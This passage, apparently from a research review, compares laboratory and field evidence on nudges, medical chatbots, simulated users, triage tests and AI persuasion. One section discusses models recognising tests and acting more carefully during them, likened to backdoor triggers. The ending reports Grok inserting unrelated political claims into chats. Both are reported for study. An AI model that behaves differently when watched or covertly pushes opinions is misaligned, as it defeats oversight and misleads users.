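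Delay may explain part of the gap. Laboratory participants answered within minutes of reading, while field participants answered days or weeks later. Among the field participants who replied soonest, three of the four significant differences disappeared, and the correlation between laboratory and field effects rose from 0.21 to 0.43. This evidence is only suggestive, because people chose when to reply, and a smaller group makes any difference harder to detect.

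Effects in the field also depend on who is exposed. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Giving people the information in a survey increased their knowledge and changed their attitudes. The real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole, but they did affect the people exposed to them.

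Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, searched economics, sociology and political science for lab experiments that researchers had explicitly paired with field experiments. They found 12 usable pairs among about 80 candidate papers, on topics that included bribery, charitable giving and splitting restaurant bills. When they ranked 21 effects by size in each setting, the correlation between the rankings was 0.73, almost the same as in psychology. Only one of those effects came from the Tallahassee study. When they included all 17 of that study's outcomes, the correlation fell to 0.56.

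Coppock and Green warned against reading too much into the agreement between laboratory and field results. Researchers choose which pairs of studies to run and publish, and omitting even a few pairs can greatly change the correlation. In a made-up example with eight pairs, leaving out two raised it from 0.14 to 0.76. Nine of the 12 field studies also measured outcomes immediately, as laboratory studies do, so the review provides little evidence about effects that have weeks to fade or build up. A later correction, *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)*, leaves the main estimate unchanged but lowers a second estimate, which allows for sampling error, from 0.80 to 0.73.

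Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas compared laboratory and field estimates on one well-defined economic question, how much a productive co-worker raises other people's output, and found close agreement. Yirka (2015), in *Study shows economic studies done in lab offer similar results*, reported this as a finding about economic studies in general, a much broader claim.

### Nudges in journals and in government

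A nudge, such as a vaccination reminder letter, steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or altering the financial stakes much. After promising academic results, governments set up "nudge units" to test nudges on a large scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the complete records of two of the largest American units and compares 126 of their trials, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals.

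In trials published in journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the increase was 1.4 points, about a sixth as much. Both figures come from randomised trials, and many of the academic trials also took place outside a laboratory, so the comparison is between published research and routine use. This is similar to the comparison a regulator has to make.

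Selective publication explains about 70% of the gap, according to DellaVigna and Linos, and small samples made it worse. In their 2020 working paper, a typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formula, that implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate had to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant.

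If the true effect of a nudge is 1.4 points, any such trial that reaches significance in the expected direction must overstate the effect at least threefold. If researchers and journals publish mainly the significant trials, the published average will be far too high even if every trial was conducted honestly. In the working paper's model, a trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of being written up and published. The nudge units' trials typically had 10,006 people in each treatment group, and the units recorded every result.

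Differences between the nudges account for most of the remaining 30%. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government units relied on letters and emails and reported tighter institutional constraints. Government trials with university researchers on the team produced effects no larger than the rest.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the result. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, while the median among people who ran nudges professionally was 1.95 points. Familiarity with published studies seems to have made forecasters too optimistic. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes growing doubt in the field since then, after inconsistent trial results and disappointing effects at scale.

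### Separating the causes of shrinkage

An effect can look smaller in the field for several reasons, and they have different implications for harm.

When publication bias explains why an effect looks smaller in the field, the effect was never as large as the published trials suggested, and a complete record of trials would have shown this without any fieldwork. A published trial reporting that a chatbot harms people needs the same scrutiny as one reporting that a reminder letter works.

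Attention differs between the laboratory and the field. People in a laboratory have made an appointment, know that someone is studying them and have little else to look at, whereas people reading a newspaper at home may be eating breakfast at the same time. The Tallahassee study cannot show how much of the gap it found came from attention, because its field participants also waited longer before answering and may never have opened the paper.

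That last possibility concerns delivery. People who never see a message lower the intention-to-treat effect, just as those who never opened the chatbot did in the invented trial. If only one person in ten sees the message, the average effect across everyone is a tenth of the effect among those who saw it. A harmful chatbot could likewise have a small average effect but a much larger one on the people who use it every day.

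Differences between the people studied in the laboratory and in the field can make an effect larger or smaller. They probably explain little of the Tallahassee gap, since both groups came from the same list of voters, although few of those invited took part and those who came to the laboratory were somewhat different. The populations differed much more in one of Coppock and Green's pairs, which compared bribery among Canadian university students in the laboratory with bribery among temporary workers in Burkina Faso. Coppock and Green also cite the many replications of Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which participants heard others give an obviously wrong answer. Most replications did not reproduce his result, and some researchers attribute this to differences between the participants.

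Coppock and Green found no study that changed one of these features at a time and held the rest constant, so nobody can say how much each usually contributes. There is also no standard factor for adjusting laboratory estimates of harm. Government nudges had a sixth of the published effect, but Mitchell's laboratory and field effects were equal on average, so dividing every estimate by six would be as arbitrary as taking it at face value.

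### Was field testing "worth the hassle"?

Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, had a more practical version of this argument. They asked whether they had to follow users into hospitals and streets to find a mobile device's faults, or could find them more cheaply in a laboratory.

In 2004 Jesper Kjeldskov and colleagues published *Is It Worth the Hassle?*, a test of a mobile patient-record system for hospital wards. Six people used it in a laboratory arranged to resemble a ward, and six others used it in a real hospital. The field test added very little, because recreating the important features of the ward was enough to find essentially the same problems. The laboratory also had the advantage that researchers could assign tasks covering every part of the system, while the hospital users did whatever their work required.

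Christian Nielsen and colleagues replied in 2006 with *It's Worth the Hassle!* They tested a different mobile system, following the same procedure in the laboratory and the field. This time the field test found significantly more problems. Some of them, involving the style of interaction and the mental effort of using the device, did not appear in the laboratory.

Yvonne Rogers and colleagues made a broader case for fieldwork in 2007. They had built a mobile device to help teams of students do scientific investigations outdoors, but when they watched students use it on site, they saw that it wasn't being used as the designers had imagined. They redesigned it substantially, and in a second outdoor study, they found that it was much easier to use and supported more collaborative learning. A test that assigns people tasks is poorly suited to discovering that they would rather do something else,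 but the researchers ran no matching laboratory test, so the study does not prove that a laboratory would have missed the problem.

Kjeldskov and Skov reviewed ten years of the dispute over laboratory and field studies in 2014 and found no definite winner. They thought researchers should ask how to do either kind of study well, and they called for longer field studies that interfere less with ordinary use.

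The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A laboratory test can reveal a confusing menu as well as a field study in a hospital can, if someone uses the menu during the test. It can also reveal problems caused by the surroundings if the researchers know which surroundings to recreate. Field studies are most valuable for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a use the designers did not foresee or a task that becomes tiring only during real work.

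### Two AI systems for medical diagnosis

An early AI system from Google showed how much those surroundings can matter. It examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In tests on stored images, it was about as accurate as a specialist, with sensitivity and specificity both above 90%. Emma Beede and colleagues studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019, and published their findings in 2020.

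The program rejected images that were too poor to assess, which came to 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so their photographs were worse than those used in development. Patients whose images were rejected had to be referred to a specialist, often at a hospital that was hard to reach, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, since the images had to be uploaded for analysis.

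All of this is consistent with the accuracy figure, which measured how well the program read usable photographs. That figure could not measure how many photographs would be unusable, or how a rejection would affect a patient who had to miss a day's work. The details are specific to one system and one period, but any test that starts with clean inputs leaves out the same kind of failure.

In the second case, the participants explained what was wrong with the experiment. *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs with help from an AI system. The system classified each lesion as cancerous, a mouth ulcer or the result of an injury. The study compared an interface that showed all the information at once with one that revealed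 it in stages, to discourage people from relying too much on the AI. Weight of advice, a measure of how far people move toward the AI's answer, was higher with the staged interface, at 0.14 compared with 0.10. With ten participants, that difference could easily be chance.

The interviews were more informative, and showed how the experiment differed from the specialists' usual work. One senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way", and would normally see the patient and consider age, smoking and dental braces. The specialists also objected to having to make immediate decisions on one case after another. In practice, they would consult an AI system occasionally, mainly about difficult cases. The researchers scored diagnoses as right or wrong, but the specialists also cared about how confident they were and how dangerous a mistake would be.

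These differences could distort findings about harm. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that working through cases without interruption may encourage people to rely on the AI, so an experiment could produce overreliance that seldom occurs in a clinic. Their own study cannot settle this because they did not observe the specialists using the system. They propose adding patient histories to the test cases, even if the AI does not use them, and following clinicians for longer.

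Laboratory experiments can include some of the real-world conditions they usually lack. In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) studied how people take AI advice under performance pressure, which is common at work but usually absent from experiments. Haduong argues that people behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they want to do it well, and that simple changes to the setting or incentives can achieve this. To study teamwork, Haduong used a tower-defence game, in which players manage limited resources to hold off attackers. The game does not resemble office work, but people play it because it is fun.

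## Model-only tests, simulated users and real users

The questions in a static benchmark usually include all the relevant facts, because the people who wrote them knew which facts mattered. In ordinary use, people write their own questions and decide what to do with the answers. Someone asking for medical advice may leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters, describe it in words that suggest something else, or ignore good advice.

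*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026; LLM stands for large language model) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first complaint and a description that a doctor could work with. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Chatbot users get this kind of help only if the model prompts them for the missing details.

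Users may also struggle to understand the reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites an older national survey in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy.

### Ten medical scenarios and four groups

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the user makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four doctors who had not worked on the scenarios then listed the conditions that might explain each one.

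The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants each worked through one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

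Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The trial detected no difference between chatbot users and the control group in choosing a course of action. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, that odds ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

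### Where the information was lost

Because the researchers had the transcripts, they could check whether a relevant condition came up at any point in a conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
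| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Some information did not get from the user to the model. On average, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but in only 69% when talking with participants. More information was lost between the model's answer and the user, since participants failed to name a relevant condition after roughly half or more of the conversations that mentioned one. Command R+ did worst on its own and best in conversation. The margins of error overlap, so that reversal could be chance, but the model-only scores did not predict which chatbot would serve people best.

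Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than they would have done by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say. One user appeared to hold back information to check the model's suggestions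 against it later.

The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK. In two cases, a model first gave correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Some users noticed errors and redirected the conversation. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how common each problem is.

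### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They added both checks after registering their plan for the human trial.

One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. But in several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario gave a correct answer. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models.

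In the other test, the researchers told a language model to act as the patient in a scenario and consult one of the three chatbots. They repeated this ten times for each combination of chatbot and scenario. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They also behaved far too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

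A simulation that was too easy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hardest. Bean and colleagues tested this with a regression. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point higher simulated score went with a 10-point higher human score. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. For naming a relevant condition, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would struggle with. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the researchers tried only one kind of simulated patient.

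### Acted illnesses and models from 2024

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, by which time developers had released much more capable models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit. A model with more medical knowledge may still present three possible conditions to someone who cannot choose between them. A model that is better at asking questions might help more.

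The participants were also only acting as patients. They earned £2.25 each, and none of them was in pain or afraid of dying, which could have made them less careful than real patients. But they had all the relevant facts in writing, whereas someone who is ill has to notice the symptoms and decide which to mention. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse overall.

Studies in 2026 have come closer to real patients, but they address different questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. The trial compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of a more structured assistant that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's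 health. Users of the structured assistants were also more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. But every group used AI, so the trial cannot show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine or a handwritten list. The researchers also surveyed participants straight after the conversation, so the answers cannot show whether the appointment went better.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that includes the missing comparison. A large public hospital in Sichuan, China, randomised access to a chatbot when patients booked appointments online. The chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and gives general medical information. The researchers suggest that this could help patients describe their problem and give them more authority in the consultation. The patients had their own symptoms and real appointments, but they had already decided to see a doctor,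 so the experiment cannot measure how a chatbot affects people who are still deciding whether to stay at home.

Neither study compares a model alone with people using it, so neither can show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The gap also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people use a chatbot to help answer 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The main study recruited 650 online workers, who received $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some had to try each question on their own before using the chatbot, while others could use it immediately. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model.

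The researchers tested the models alone in two main ways. In one, the model could reply only with the letter of its answer, as many public leaderboards require. In the other, it answered freely and a second model picked out its choice. Averaged over the two models and five sets of questions, the letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the chatbot by 21 percentage points, and the free-text score differed by 10. About half of the apparent gap between the letter-only score and users' accuracy therefore came from the answer format.

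The benchmark also overstated the difference between the models. On free-text answers, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the chatbots, the difference was only 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried the question first. Chang and colleagues found that people introduced ambiguity in the conversations that wasn't in the original questions, but also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to catch.

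Unlike the chatbot users in the medical trial, people who used GPT-4o for mathematics did significantly better than people working alone. They still did worse than GPT-4o by itself. The results of the two studies probably differ partly because a mathematics question contains everything needed to solve it, so the user does not have to work out what is relevant. The comparison groups also differed, since the medical control group could search the internet.

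For individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and that of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two accuracies had followed the same distribution. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone improved the correlation only somewhat, to 0.63 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.55 for those who answered first.

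### How simulated users differ from people

ChatBench also reports somewhat encouraging results for simulated users. After Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, its correlation with human accuracy on other questions rose by 0.22 to 0.26. The simulator had the advantage of learning from people doing the same kind of task.

Simulators without that advantage are less convincing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that AI systems succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and it also measured where the two differ. The tasks came from a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The researchers combined six measures of how closely simulated customers resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The measures cover communication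 style, how users share information, seek clarification and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how users rate the agent afterwards.

Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, scored 76.0. It was weakest on communication style, at 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people. Simulators tended to provide all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to object. Each of these differences makes the task easier for the agent. A test with such simulated users would probably not include the incomplete first messages that caused problems in the medical trial.

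Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than human users did. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in place of the human users, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%.

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Four models trained to simulate users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models. This is compatible with the improvement in ChatBench, because those four models had not learned from people doing these customer-service tasks. Researchers still need to check a simulator on each new task, even if it worked well on another.

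The human benchmark in this study may not reflect how real customers behave, because the 451 participants were paid to play customers and given written instructions about what they wanted. Real customers who are about to miss a flight may behave even less like the simulators than these participants did.

Researchers also need to check the scoring of simulated conversations separately from the realism of the simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares safety ratings from VERA-MH, the mental-health test, with those of expert clinicians. Close agreement would mean that the automated scorer judges transcripts much as a clinician does, but not that people at risk of suicide write like the simulated users.

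### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, showed that making tests more realistic does not always make their results more accurate.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Over three days in January, they gave it short case descriptions written by clinicians (vignettes) and had it choose one of four letters. D meant going to an emergency department now, C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and A and B were less urgent. The chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *CARE-Bench* notes that the chatbot also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

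The instructions resembled those of an exam. The chatbot had to pick a letter using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered the vignettes a conservative test because real patients leave out symptoms and so give a chatbot less information.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) disagreed in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They argued that patients describe symptoms indirectly, run them together and emphasise irrelevant details. In ordinary use, a chatbot can ask patients to clarify. Some of these differences between vignettes and real conversations make triage harder and others make it easier, so we can't assume that a chatbot will do no worse in practice than it does on vignettes.

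To test the exam format, they used a language model to write 17 scenarios and gave them to five recent models. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models received patient-style messages and could answer freely. For an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

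This result was not enough to show that chatbots would do well in a realistic test, because the experiment had changed the wording, instructions and answer format all at once and had not used Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios. In a later version of the paper, the team therefore rewrote the original 60 vignettes in patients' language, keeping every fact, and had a physician check the rewrites. The six models they tested did worse on the realistic versions than on the originals.

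| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models scored highest overall when they read patients' language and chose a lettered answer, so patients' language did not lower accuracy by itself. They scored lowest when they read patients' language and answered in free text, which is the most lifelike of the four versions. In that version they under-triaged 50.0% of emergencies, almost exactly the rate that Fraile Navarro and colleagues had set out to challenge.

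The answers themselves were less alarming than that number. Two language models had assigned a letter to each free-text answer, and every emergency they marked as under-triaged had received a C. One vignette described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, using symptoms alone. The tested models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketone levels immediately and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The scorers had instructions to grade the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often recorded a C. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time. A clinician rated 20 of 23 free-text answers as safe, although the sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases.

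Fraile Navarro and colleagues also examined the original 51.6%, which represents 33 failures in 64 responses. The responses came from only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, each presented in 16 variations. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, so the failure rate for diabetic ketoacidosis was 5 in 32, or about 16%. The reviewing clinician did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. The 51.6% therefore depended largely on a disputed judgment about asthma, though many readers took it as a general failure rate for emergencies.

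The evidence did not fully support either side's original conclusion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural interaction corrects poor triage, and narrowed their paper's title and conclusions. They could not show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because they tested models through a developer interface rather than the product itself. They also collected a separate response for each format, so a change in the score could reflect a change in the advice, in how the scorers read it, or both.

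The most lifelike version used realistic wording but still ended after one message. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% of the answers included a question for the patient, which went unanswered. In real use, the patient might have reported a glucose reading and received different advice. Making the input more realistic without letting the conversation continue therefore created a new distortion.

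A test designer therefore has to show that added realism improves a test, by changing one feature at a time and, where possible, comparing the results with what happens in real use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so a model can ask questions and get the same answers in every run. This would avoid relying on a simulated patient, but someone would still have to decide what a real patient would know and say.

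### Tests informed by real conversations

Researchers can also base simulated users on records of how people talk to chatbots. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, did this in a mental-health evaluation published in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges graded the models' responses for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

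According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns. Transluce did not read the real conversations, but used these patterns to make its simulated users more lifelike. It also published a dataset describing how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and a template of its legal agreements with the companies. Keeping the conversations from Transluce protects users' privacy, but outsiders must rely on the companies to find and describe the relevant chats accurately.

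The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. As in OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm, many of the cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative because Transluce could repeat the conversations with the same user profiles, whereas no two real users have the same conversation.

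Outside testers usually send their prompts through an API, the interface a company provides for software developers, while most consumers use the company's app. The app may have different instructions, safety filters and features, so an API test could miss protections that users have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that, apart from banners directing people to sources of help, the models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API.

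API results seem to be a reasonable guide to the apps for these mental-health behaviours, but they may not be for other behaviours or for specialised products such as ChatGPT Health. Transluce could not compare API and app results for older models such as GPT-4o, which companies had removed from their apps but still offered to developers. Those older models are the ones associated with reported suicides and cases of psychosis, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

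### Models that recognise a test

Models may also recognise unrealistic tests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite 2025 research reporting that language models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and note that this may change their behaviour. Instructions to answer with a single letter and ask no questions are an obvious clue. If a model is more careful during tests, its score will understate the harm it does in ordinary use. This resembles the problem with hidden triggers in Hubinger's experiment, except that here the trigger would be whatever distinguishes real use from a test. Recognition could also make a model look worse, for instance if it gives a textbook answer to a patient's message because it treats the message as an exam question. The triage experiments cannot show how much recognition mattered, because the instructions that make the test recognisable also restrict what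 the model can say. Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by modelling the prompts on real conversations, and they can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in usage data. If the two differ on otherwise similar conversations, the test score is a poor guide to ordinary use, whether or not recognition is the cause.

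## Persuasion in experiments and in everyday chatbot use

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. These experiments measure the effect of having that conversation, but in ordinary use it may never happen, because people mostly ask chatbots about other things. To estimate how much a chatbot changes opinion across a population, researchers also need to know its users' **exposure**, meaning how many of them encounter the persuasive content and how much of it they encounter.

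### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller made a similar distinction in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first receives a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. According to *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, reception depends mainly on how closely someone follows politics. Following politics also helps people notice when a message conflicts with their views, and *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that they resist such messages only if they notice the conflict. People who follow politics closely may therefore be the most likely to receive a message but the least likely to accept it if it conflicts with their views.

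If a message affects only the people it reaches, its average effect on a population is

share of people exposed × average effect among the exposed.

Multiplying the exposure rate by the effect measured in an experiment predicts the average effect in ordinary use only if the measured effect is that for people who would be exposed in ordinary life. Suppose 10% of users like to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a persuasive conversation would move them by 0.1 SD. The other 90% never raise the subject, but such a conversation would move them by 0.4 SD. An experiment that paid a random sample of users to discuss politics would find an average effect of 0.37 SD. Multiplying that by the 10% exposure rate gives 0.037 SD, but the true average effect in ordinary use is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 SD.

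Researchers often have to guess what share of people a message reached, and their estimate of its persuasiveness can depend heavily on that guess. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, calculates a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people reached who donated because of the rhetoric. The same data give a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have, and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

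### Conversations that researchers pay for

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

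These participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they continued for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. However, they had signed up for a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may not sustain such demanding discussions in ordinary life. The researchers call this perhaps the most important limit on the practical effect of AI persuasion.

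*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Talking to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would have the same effect.

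Evidence on how AI compares with human persuaders has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between the models and humans (0.02 SD). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models against much stronger opponents. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

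The models' advantage came largely from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. A donation is better evidence of a change in behaviour than a survey answer, although the money came from the researchers.

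Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the AI's effect on a new donation decision was not detectable either. These experiments show that a model can outperform skilled people in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, but they can't show how many people would choose to have such conversations.

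### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, first ran two survey experiments, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of people making the case. In the first experiment, chatbots and videos each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

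They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. If each of these conversations had the 5-point lasting effect, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The $48 figure is for recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had only about 110,000 active US users, so reaching all of them and persuading people at the same rate would yield 5,500 votes.

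The comparison heavily discounts the effect of video advertising but does not discount the chatbot's effect at all. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the cost estimate uses the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The published figures are therefore most useful as an upper bound on the chatbot's cost advantage, which is only about twofold even with assumptions that strongly favour the chatbot.

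### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot could reach people without advertising, by telling the chatbot to slip political arguments into conversations they are already having. In May 2025, for instance, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

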